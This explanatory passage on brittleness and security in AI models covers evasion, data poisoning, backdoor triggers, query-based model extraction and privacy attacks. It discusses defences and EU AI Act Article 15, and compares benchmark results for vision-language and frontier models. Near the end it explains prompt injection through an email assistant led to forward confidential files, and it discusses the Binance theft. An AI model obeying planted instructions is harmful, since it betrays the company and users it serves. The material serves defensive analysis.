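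They compare this to protecting a message. A sender can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes on arrival. Suppose the checksum is the sum of the digits. An instruction to pay 120 has a checksum of 3, and if noise turns it into 170, the digits add up to 8 and the receiver notices. But a forger who changes the amount to 920 can send a new checksum of 11. To stop the forger, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. A good score on foggy or noisy pictures is similar to a checksum, because it is evidence that a system can handle accidental changes but little evidence that it can withstand an opponent.

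Some sources define safety more broadly. Lin and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety problem. The narrower meanings are more useful here because safety and security problems often have the same cause but need different tests.

The pneumonia detector that relied on a metal token in X-rays failed by accident on scans from new hospitals, but someone who knew about the token might also have been able to change a result by adding or removing one. Lin and colleagues write that safety also depends on security, since an attacker who hijacks a car can cause a crash. They add that fixing one problem can create another, so developers have to test both safety and security again after each change.

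### One failing input, used many times

Suppose a filter with frozen parameters always gives the same answer to the same input, and errs on one input in 10,000. In a million ordinary uses, it makes about 100 errors, scattered among different users.

An attacker can look for one of these errors by trying inputs at random. The chance of finding at least one in n tries is:

Chance of success = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

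If a filter fails on 0.01% of inputs, an attacker trying inputs at random has a 63% chance of finding a failure within 10,000 tries and a 95% chance within 30,000. The average search takes 10,000 tries, or about 17 minutes at ten a second. The attacker can then reuse the failing input on every identical copy of the filter, which raises the error rate for that attacker from 0.01% to 100%.

Making the filter ten times as accurate reduces the accidental errors from 100 to ten. The attacker's search takes ten times as long, but that is still under three hours, and once found, the attack works as well as before. By contrast, a con artist who fools one bank clerk can't be sure of fooling the next.

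The example assumes that each attempt takes little time or money and that any error helps the attacker. An attacker who has to install a fake road sign each time will make far fewer attempts, and a fraudster gains nothing from an error that blocks a legitimate payment.

A second check is an obvious remedy, but its value depends on how often it fails on the same inputs as the first:

Chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first does

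| Share of the first check's failures that also defeat the second | Ordinary cases in which both fail | Average search at ten random tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent errors) | 1 in 100 million | 116 days |
| 20% | 1 in 50,000 | 83 minutes |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 17 minutes |

Two networks trained on similar data probably don't have independent errors, since adversarial examples made for one often fool the other.

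Independent errors don't guarantee a long search either. Suppose one check examines a payment's text and the other its timing, and the attacker can vary these separately. If the system reveals which check rejected the payment, the attacker can defeat the checks one at a time, which takes about 20,000 tries on average instead of 100 million. Similarly, if a four-digit lock clicked at each correct digit, a thief could open it in at most 40 tries instead of 10,000. The system should therefore reveal only the combined result.

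### Attacks by stage and access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard classification of attacks on AI. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers predictive systems, which classify or forecast, separately from generative ones. Most narrow systems in this section are predictive.

The classification sorts attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants, and what the attacker controls and knows. An attacker may want wrong outputs (a violation of integrity), a slow or useless system (availability), or private information (privacy). *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, uses nearly the same three goals for its list of eleven attacks.

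The table lists the main attacks on predictive systems. The last column follows from how each attack works and is not part of NIST's classification.

| Attack | Stage and access | Result | Does it depend on brittleness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use; control of the input | A wrong output on that input | Yes |
| Energy-latency attack | In use; ability to send inputs | A slow or expensive system | No |
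| Availability poisoning | Training; control of some examples | A model that is worse at everything | No |
| Targeted poisoning | Training; control of some examples | Wrong outputs on a few chosen inputs | No, because training teaches the error |
| Backdoor poisoning | Usually both; some training examples and the later input | Wrong outputs whenever a trigger is present | It creates a new weakness |
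| Model poisoning | Training or supply; control of parameters | Any of the failures above | No |
| Model extraction | In use; ability to send inputs | A copy of the model, or details about it | No, but the copy helps with evasion |
| Attacks on data privacy | In use; ability to send inputs | Facts about the training data | No |

Evasion attacks use adversarial examples and other altered inputs to make a model err. An attacker with full knowledge of the model can calculate which changes will do the most damage. An attacker who sees only the model's answers can make small changes to an input and keep those that bring it closer to an error. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it, and hope the same inputs fool the original.

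These methods are harder to use where inputs must follow strict rules. An attacker can slightly change any pixel in a picture, but an altered program still has to run, and altered network traffic still has to follow the network's protocols. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of security software in which attacks designed for pictures produced inputs that could not exist in practice.

### Tampered training data

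Poisoning works even on a model that learns its training distribution perfectly, because the attacker changes that distribution. A simple spam filter compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose "meeting" appears in 2 of 1,000 spam messages and 100 of 1,000 legitimate ones, so it is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker then sends 200 more spam messages containing the word. It now appears in 202 of 1,200 spam messages, or 17%, compared with 10% of legitimate mail, so the filter starts to treat it as a sign of spam.

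In 2008, researchers described a similar attack, meant to make a spam filter block so much real mail that people would stop using it. Checking the labels would not reveal the attack in the example, because the attacker's messages really are spam and all the labels are correct.

A backdoor is more selective. The attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to some training pictures and gives them all the same label, such as "authorised". The model learns to connect the mark with that label. Ordinary test pictures don't contain the mark, so the test score stays high, but anyone who later shows the system the mark gets the answer the attacker chose. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition.

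A backdoor is hard to find because it is in effect a shortcut that someone built on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. A defender who examined the pneumonia detector's data would have had the same difficulty deciding whether the metal tokens were an accident.

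Developers can remove suspicious examples before training. One early method leaves out any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added. This can catch poisoning that damages the whole model, but it may miss an attack on a few chosen inputs, which barely changes overall accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues call such targeted attacks notoriously hard to defend against, and recommend ordinary protections such as controlling who can change the data and recording where it came from.

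### Theft of the model or its data

A thief can sometimes copy a model by querying it, without breaking into the computer that runs it. Suppose a fraud filter takes 20 numbers describing a payment, multiplies each by a secret weight, adds the results and a constant, and reports the total. An input of 20 zeros reveals the constant. Setting one number at a time to 1, with the rest at 0, and subtracting the constant from the total then reveals each weight, so 21 queries are enough to copy the filter exactly.

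Large neural networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues report that extracting an exact copy is impossible in general, and that even building an equivalent one can take too much computation to be practical. But a thief may need only a rough copy. The theft doesn't depend on brittleness, but the thief can then search the copy in private for inputs that make it fail.

Attacks on data privacy work because models often do better on examples from their training data. One of the simplest compares the model's penalty L on a person's record with its average penalty on training examples. If the record's penalty is lower, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. A correct guess can reveal the person's diagnosis if the model was trained only on patients with a rare disease.

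Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding randomness to training. Its standard guarantee is:

Probability of any result with a person's record ≤ e^ε × probability of that result without it

The same limit applies with the two cases swapped. If ε is 0.1, including the record changes any probability by at most about 11%. But small values of ε usually reduce accuracy, so developers often choose large ones. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, which allows a probability to change by a factor of over 300 million. The actual protection may be much better than this worst-case bound, and Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring it with test attacks. Differential privacy protects the training data but doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

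### A malware filter and a camera

When a company sells a malware filter that runs on customers' computers, attackers can buy it too. They can test altered programs on their own copy as often as they like without the company noticing. Their main constraint is that the altered program must still do its harm. A version that gets past their copy will get past every customer's copy until the company sends an update.

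A bank's fraud filter may be just as brittle but is harder to attack, because it runs on the bank's computers and an attacker can test it only by making real transactions. Each test takes money and an account, which the bank can close.

An attacker trying to fool a camera that controls a door can change their own appearance but not the camera or the lighting, and has to make each attempt in person. Researchers have still misled face recognition systems by wearing printed eyeglass frames. The building's owner also has to trust whoever trained the system not to have included a backdoor.

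The three systems could each make exactly one error in 10,000 and still have very different security profiles, so a buyer can learn little about a system's security from its accuracy alone.

### What real attackers do

Criminals mostly have easier options, which is a serious objection to worrying much about any of this. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that research on AI security is extensive but documented incidents are relatively few. Attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on a model.

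The case is strongest for network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. Many academic attacks on models use gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect a model's error. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) finds these attacks impractical against intrusion detectors, because outsiders can't see a detector's parameters and normally can't query it. It cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection.

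*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had presented as real-world attacks, mostly from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some cases, the attack would not have achieved what a real criminal wanted. In others, academics had attacked a working system without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

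The incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe mostly fit this picture:

- **Identity checks:** In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for US state agencies. People wore masks or used deepfakes and pictures of others, hoping to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, prosecutors said a man had used wigs to verify fake driving licences in a $2.5 million fraud.
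- **Phishing pages:** A commercial detector marked 4,600 web pages as uncertain, and researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images.
- **Spam:** Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious emails would get through.
- **Malware:** Someone submitted many similar samples of one family of ransomware through a popular virus-sharing platform, which caused the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family.

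The objection is right about the attackers' methods, but it doesn't show that brittleness is harmless. Cropping and blurring are close to the everyday distortions that make image classifiers less accurate, so the phishing attackers were probably exploiting the same weakness without any mathematics. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without access to gradients could make random changes, keep the best one and repeat. The identity frauds are weaker evidence, because a wig or a mask might have fooled a busy human clerk too.

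Incident counts are also probably too low, because successful attacks leave less evidence than failed ones. The phishing researchers, for example, looked only at pages the detector had marked as uncertain, so their 100 examples exclude any page it confidently accepted. Even so, a company with limited money should probably protect its passwords and test its filter on simple alterations before paying for defences against optimised attacks.

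### What narrowness gives the defender

A narrow system's fixed interface helps its defender too. A road-sign reader needs only pictures of one size, so the defender can block everything else. A spam filter can mislabel an email, but it can't carry out instructions hidden in the text, as a general model that acts on messages can.

The fixed interface also limits the direct consequences of an error. If a bank lets its filter approve payments of at most £500, and no more than three a day from one account, then an input that fools the filter every time can cost the bank at most £1,500 per account per day. The limit holds however the filter fails, so the bank can contain a weakness without understanding it. An attacker with 1,000 accounts could still take £1.5 million a day, so the bank also needs an overall limit.

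The indirect consequences of an error may be far larger than the direct ones. A malware filter outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", but a program it wrongly labels safe may be able to do anything on the customer's computer. The consequences are limited only if the systems connected to the filter are also limited in what they can do.

A narrow system also has no aims of its own, so the defender has to anticipate the attacker's plans but doesn't have to consider whether the filter itself is trying to get around the controls. A rule placed between the filter and the payment system will stay there unless a person removes it.

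### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

Operational defences change how people use a model without changing the model itself. One is to refuse inputs that look unlike the training data, which can catch accidents such as a blank image or a disconnected sensor. However, Su and colleagues' tests showed that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar.

People can easily underestimate how much review work a detector creates when errors are rare. In the earlier example, a detector that flagged 5% of a million inputs would send about 50,000 for review. Even if it caught all 100 errors, staff would have to examine 500 inputs for each error they prevented.

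Deliberate attacks are harder to detect, because the attacker can look for an input that fools both the classifier and the detector. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples in this way. Vassilev and colleagues cite later work showing that detecting these examples is as difficult as building a classifier that resists them.

### Independent sensors and query limits

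A second sensor helps most when it measures something physically different. Paint can change how a road sign looks to a camera, but not the sign's position on a stored map. A second camera running the same software adds little protection. Vassilev and colleagues report mixed evidence on models that combine several kinds of data, such as pictures and text. Some studies found that combining them gave some resistance to attack, while others successfully attacked all of them at once.

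Limiting queries slows an attacker's search. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, a random search of 10,000 queries takes 100 days from one account, and an efficient search of 1,000 queries takes ten. An attacker with 100 accounts can finish the random search in one day, so the limit is much less useful when accounts are free than when they are expensive or need proof of identity.

Attackers can also practise on an imitation of a system before attacking the real one. Researchers evaded the security company Proofpoint's email protection system by training their own model to imitate it, then using what they learned against the real system. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get around limits on queries and detection of suspicious ones.

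### Monitoring and updates

An attacker who has found an input that makes the system fail benefits by using it repeatedly, and a defender can watch for this repetition. If the attacker uses the input 1,000 times a day, a fix after 30 days allows 30,000 successful attacks, while a fix after two days allows 2,000. In the earlier example, making the filter ten times as accurate delayed the first attack by only a few hours. Quicker repair may therefore improve security more than a large gain in accuracy.

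Blocking an exact input is simple, but an attacker can vary it, as later attackers did with KataGo's rings. The defender also has to find out that the filter was wrong. A bank may hear about a fraudulent payment only when the customer complains weeks later, and a company may never learn that someone copied its model.

Regular updates also make an attacker's knowledge outdated. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against detectors that keep changing. But if the updates use outside data, an attacker can corrupt them. The attacks on Gmail and VirusTotal both relied on systems that continuously learned from new samples. A company can update often and reduce this risk by checking new data first, though every check delays the response to real changes.

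### Human fallback

The phishing detector sent its uncertain cases to security analysts, who could recognise a cropped or blurred logo. If each page took two minutes, the 4,600 cases would have taken about 153 hours, or an hour and a half for each adversarial example. Some of that time would still have been useful, because the other uncertain pages also had to be classified.

An attacker can overwhelm human reviewers by sending thousands of strange but harmless inputs, so that real attacks wait in the queue or tired staff approve them. Waymo had a similar problem when a power cut caused its cars to send too many requests for confirmation at once. A system therefore needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers. A bank can hold a payment overnight, but a car in traffic has to act within seconds.

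People also see only the cases that the system sends them, so a confident error reaches them only if the company also has staff check a random sample of confident decisions. If one in 10,000 confident decisions is wrong, a daily sample of 1,000 will contain an error about once every ten days. An attack that makes up 1% of the traffic would appear in that sample about ten times on its first day.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

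European law will require some of these measures for "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, and requires providers to declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions. An ordinary spam or fraud filter would usually not count as high-risk.

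The article deals with accidents and attacks separately. Its robustness paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by dealing with people or other systems. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this. Providers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become part of later inputs.

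The cybersecurity paragraph requires systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, poisoned models, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. This list covers most of the attacks in NIST's classification.

The article doesn't set a maximum error rate or say which attacks a system must withstand. That flexibility makes sense for a law that covers both medical devices and recruitment software, but it leaves providers unsure what is enough. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the provisions and want legal terms and machine learning research to match more closely.

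None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote identification by face.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

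Article 15 has large exceptions. A system on the market before the requirements take effect for it has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to AI in cars, aircraft or machinery, which have their own safety laws. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but not its robustness requirements.

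Technical standards are meant to show providers how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the others for high-risk systems. Until more appear, providers must rely on other guidance, such as the robustness guideline from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, which covers monitoring, backup plans and systems that continue to learn.

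## Do more general models lose this brittleness?

General models train on far more varied data than a spam filter or a Go program, so fewer inputs should be unfamiliar to them. Image classifiers are the easiest models to use to check whether more varied data reduces brittleness or only improves average performance, because researchers have tested them in the same ways for years.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures

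In 2021, John Miller and colleagues tested many classifiers on pairs of datasets, one familiar and one shifted. The pairs included everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. In most pairs, a classifier's accuracy on the familiar data closely predicted its accuracy on the shifted data, whatever its design. The results fell along a line, much as Recht and colleagues had found for ImageNet-V2. The relationship was weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue slides from a new hospital.

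One classifier can therefore beat another on unfamiliar pictures simply because it is better at all pictures. In 2020, Rohan Taori and colleagues had proposed a measure that removes this advantage:

Effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − the accuracy that the line predicts

The line comes from models trained in the ordinary way on the familiar dataset. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues' line predicts that a classifier with 76.2% accuracy on the original test will get about 64.4% on the new photographs. If it gets 70.1%, its effective robustness is 5.7 points. Most of the classifiers Taori and colleagues tested had effective robustness close to zero, and the main exceptions had trained on larger and more varied datasets.

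### CLIP's training data

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, seemed to avoid this brittleness. It learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web, without using ImageNet's labelled training set. Alec Radford and colleagues compared its best version with ResNet-101, an ordinary ImageNet classifier that was equally accurate on the original ImageNet test.

| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
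| ImageNet, original test | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Sketches of ImageNet's categories | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ObjectNet (household objects in odd positions) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled earlier networks) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row overstates CLIP's lead. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, explain that ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong, so a close relative such as ResNet-101 was bound to do badly. The images in the other rows were not selected this way, and CLIP's lead on sketches and objects in odd positions is still very large.

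Radford and colleagues then specialised CLIP for ImageNet by fitting its output to the dataset's labels. Accuracy on the original test rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly.

CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways, including the amount of training data, the variety of that data and the use of captions. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues varied these separately and found that the variety of the training pictures explained most of CLIP's effective robustness, while learning from captions contributed little.

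Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues later examined what kind of variety in the training data matters. Removing the training pictures most similar to the test pictures lowered performance surprisingly little, so CLIP was not just recalling near-copies. But when they trained CLIP-type models only on natural photographs, with no drawings or other artistic images, the models lost much of their advantage on such images. CLIP had done well on sketches largely because the web is full of them, so they were not unfamiliar to it as they were to ResNet-101.

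This is useful for recognising sketches, but it gives little reason to expect success on inputs that are also rare on the web. CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on heavily distorted pictures in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

### Vision-language models under distortion

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question about it, and answers in words. It is much more general than a classifier, and it might use its knowledge of the world to make up for a poor picture.

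Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested this on 11 openly available models. They altered the pictures in 49 ways, most at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. They used two sets of questions. Removing the pictures lowered the models' scores by an average of 46.7 points on 869 questions from a test called MMBench, but by only 11.9 points on 532 professional-level questions. A model can appear robust on questions like the professional-level ones because it barely uses the picture.

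Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of the mild changes to the MMBench pictures lowered accuracy by no more than one point, or about nine questions. A few changes lowered it much more, and how bad a picture looked did not reliably predict how much accuracy fell. The table gives average losses for nine of the models.

| Change to the picture | Accuracy lost on MMBench |
|---|---|
| Upside down | 10.3 points |
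| Inverted colours | 10.1 points |
| Mild "glass blur", as if through frosted glass | 8.1 points |
| Mirror image | 6.9 points |
| Greyscale | 3.2 points |
| Severe darkening | 1.6 points |

Each model lost between 26 and 34 points in its worst setting. The largest losses came from upsampling (a form of resizing) and elastic stretching. Saxena and colleagues suggest this is because most of these models cut a picture into small patches, and such changes disturb the shapes within and across patches. They did not test this explanation directly.

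Some of the losses in the table probably come from outdated answers rather than brittleness, because the researchers changed the pictures but kept the original answers. Inverting the colours turns a red car cyan, and mirroring the picture moves an object from left to right, so a model that described the new picture correctly could be marked wrong. Blur and resizing don't have this problem, because they leave the right answer unchanged.

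Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a more demanding test called BENCH-C. They selected 849 of 4,000 multiple-choice questions, favouring varied ones on which three small models changed their answers as the pictures got worse. They applied 19 distortions at five strengths and tested 13 models. Because the questions were selected this way, the results show how models fail, but not how often they would fail in ordinary use.

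On average, distortion turned 23% of the right answers into wrong ones and 10% of the wrong answers into right ones. Blur did the most damage to answers that had been right. Overall accuracy understates how unstable the models were, because lucky corrections offset some of the new errors. Models also sometimes kept the right answer but gave it a lower probability.

The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL, lost the most accuracy, falling 11.5 points from 66.7% to 55.2%, while the least accurate, Emu3-Chat, fell from 35.2% to 31.1%. A model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose, so these drops don't show that better models are more brittle. If every question had four options, guessing would score 25%, and Qwen2.5-VL would have lost 28% of its advantage over guessing, compared with 40% for Emu3-Chat. With distorted pictures, Qwen2.5-VL was still more accurate than six of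 the other models were with clean ones.

### Whether size helps

A model's size alone doesn't reliably predict how brittle it is. Saxena and colleagues measured the share of settings in which a model lost more than a tenth of its MMBench accuracy. This share was 3.8% for both the smallest Qwen3-VL model, with 4 billion parameters, and the largest, with 30 billion, but 9.0% for an InternVL3.5 model with 14 billion. Differences between families were larger than differences between sizes. The larger Qwen3-VL models made fewer errors in total, partly because they also made fewer on clean pictures.

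Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 pictures that two models had both answered correctly. Accuracy fell by three points for both the model with 7 billion parameters and the one with half a billion. The models also differed in design and numerical precision, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of size. In another comparison, larger size seemed to help within one model family, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance.

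None of these models is among the strongest available in late 2026. Outsiders can send questions to the leading models but can't inspect them.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on questions that people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising. Others involve reading a chart, following an arrow or editing a string of letters.

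The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. The Google researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved the original. They also included only questions that at least one model from a panel of earlier models had answered incorrectly. Each of the 18 models then answered every question six times, without tools.

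The main score is the chance that a model, given four tries at each of the four questions in a family, answers correctly all 16 times. The table gives this score for the whole exam and for two of its four subject areas.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times | Maths and symbols, all 16 | Vision, all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
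| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged only 86% on the stricter score. Some of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that made errors independently on 2.2% of tries would get 16 in a row right 70% of the time (0.978^16). GPT-6.2 Astra had that error rate but scored 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few questions.

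GPT-6.2 Astra got about 97.5% of the questions right on all four tries and about 2.1%, or 11 questions, wrong on all four. Its results were mixed on almost none of them. When it did less reasoning before answering, it still failed about 2.1% of questions every time, but its results varied on another 7%. The extra reasoning removed nearly all of its occasional errors but left the consistent ones. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model never got right.

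Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they solve nearly every family at least once. That standard is very lenient, since a family counts as solved if one answer in 16 is correct. A model that always solved three of a family's four questions and never solved the fourth would meet it. Most of the best model's remaining errors are better described as an inability to solve particular questions than as unreliability.

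Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models mostly misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and symbols, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. A model can check its arithmetic by working through the steps again, but if it misread the picture, more steps may repeat the mistake.

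In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered a well-known version of the question instead of the one it received. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This looks like the shortcuts found in image classifiers, because recognising a riddle almost always gives the right answer when the riddle is in its usual form.

The exam does not show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the leading models' single-try scores, and nobody tested people on 16 tries. People also worked without calculators or copy and paste. The selection of questions affected both people's and models' scores, because it favoured questions that most people got right and that some earlier model got wrong. People and models differed most clearly in the kinds of questions they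 got wrong. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision, the models' weakest area, and worst on maths and symbols, the models' strongest.

### Uneven abilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading systems excel at difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. Researchers often call this pattern "jagged" intelligence. The report lists unfamiliar interfaces, unusual problems and less common languages among the systems' difficulties, and the training data probably included few examples of each.

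An average can hide these gaps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a scheme that divides human intelligence into ten areas and adapts psychological tests to measure each. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%, but both models scored very unevenly across the areas and were severely weak in long-term memory. A user whose task depends on remembering last month's conversation would learn little from the overall score.

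The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that ordinary benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for a particular test. Epoch's tasks instead require a model to gather context and use tools. The highest-scoring models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks.

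Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra came first and Claude Fable 5.2 ninth. Someone choosing a model from either result alone could easily pick the wrong one for the other kind of work.

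The differences are smaller among tasks with checkable answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

Not all of this is brittleness. Hong found that models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. A model that does this on every project lacks a skill. The four-question families in Humanity's First Exam measure brittleness more directly, because they change a task's details but not the skill it requires. Still, a user who can't predict where a model is weak will have much the same experience whether the model lacks a skill or is brittle.

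### Planted instructions

A model that learns to do more can also fail in new ways. CLIP learned to read because many web pictures contain writing. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod because it could read the label.

Jia and colleagues tested CLIP-type models on 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading labels attached. Versions of CLIP trained to resist tiny pixel changes were right only 31.6% of the time, less often than standard CLIP. They also did worse on ImageNet-A, so training against one kind of altered input had made them weaker against others. A newer family, SigLIP2, was the most robust in nearly all the tests, which Jia and colleagues think may be due to more varied training data.

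Language models have a similar weakness with more serious consequences. A model receives the user's request and the document it is working on as one sequence of text. Markers can show where each part begins, but the model learned how to treat them from examples, so it may mishandle an unusual document. If the document contains instructions, the model may follow them as though they came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

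Suppose an AI assistant sorts a company's email and can also send messages. An outsider could send the company an email containing instructions to forward confidential files, and the assistant might follow them. Even if it ignored such instructions 99% of the time, and each attempt were independent, 300 emails would give the outsider a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Developers train models to disregard instructions in untrusted text, and they screen incoming documents. These measures make attacks harder, but preventing this kind of hijacking was still a research priority in mid-2026. Concerns about reliability and security were also slowing the adoption of AI agents. Safeguards outside the model are more dependable. Planted text can do much less harm if the assistant can't open confidential files, or if a person has to approve every message it sends.

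A narrow filter can have this kind of protection with almost no loss of usefulness, because it only outputs a label. With a general assistant, every permission the company removes also prevents the assistant from doing something useful. The tasks that make a general model valuable are often also the ones that an attacker could use to do harm after hijacking it.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's investigation found the hackers had used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's own AI tools. The FBI blamed North Korea.

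Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames staff who relied on AI to write software. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

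The theft is also an uncertain example of planted instructions. Hackers who control an engineer's computer or account can give an AI tool orders directly, without hiding any text in what it reads. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*, reports that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials linked to the affected engineers, which suggests that stolen access mattered. In that case, the tool may have worked as designed while following the hackers' orders. Limits on the tool's permissions would help against both kinds of attack, because the damage depends on how much the tool can do.

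### Is brittleness shrinking or moving?

This evidence could mean that brittleness is steadily shrinking. Newer image classifiers do better on new photographs than the old trend line predicts, and most mild distortions barely affect vision-language models. Progress on Humanity's First Exam has also been fast. Claude Fable 5.1 got 49.7% of families right all 16 times, and Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%.

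The other reading is that more general models are still brittle, but on inputs that are rarer or of a different kind. CLIP succeeded with sketches largely because its training data included many of them. A model that handles fog and darkness may still fail on a resized picture, and a model that can follow written instructions can also follow them from someone who shouldn't be directing it.

Rising scores on a fixed test could mean that models are becoming less brittle, or that they now fail in ways the test doesn't cover. Every question in Humanity's First Exam was answered incorrectly by at least one model from the first half of 2026 or shortly after, so the exam is good for checking whether later models have overcome those failures. But it may not include questions that expose failures specific to the new models. KataGo's developers had the same problem when the program learned to beat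 earlier attackers and then lost to new ones.

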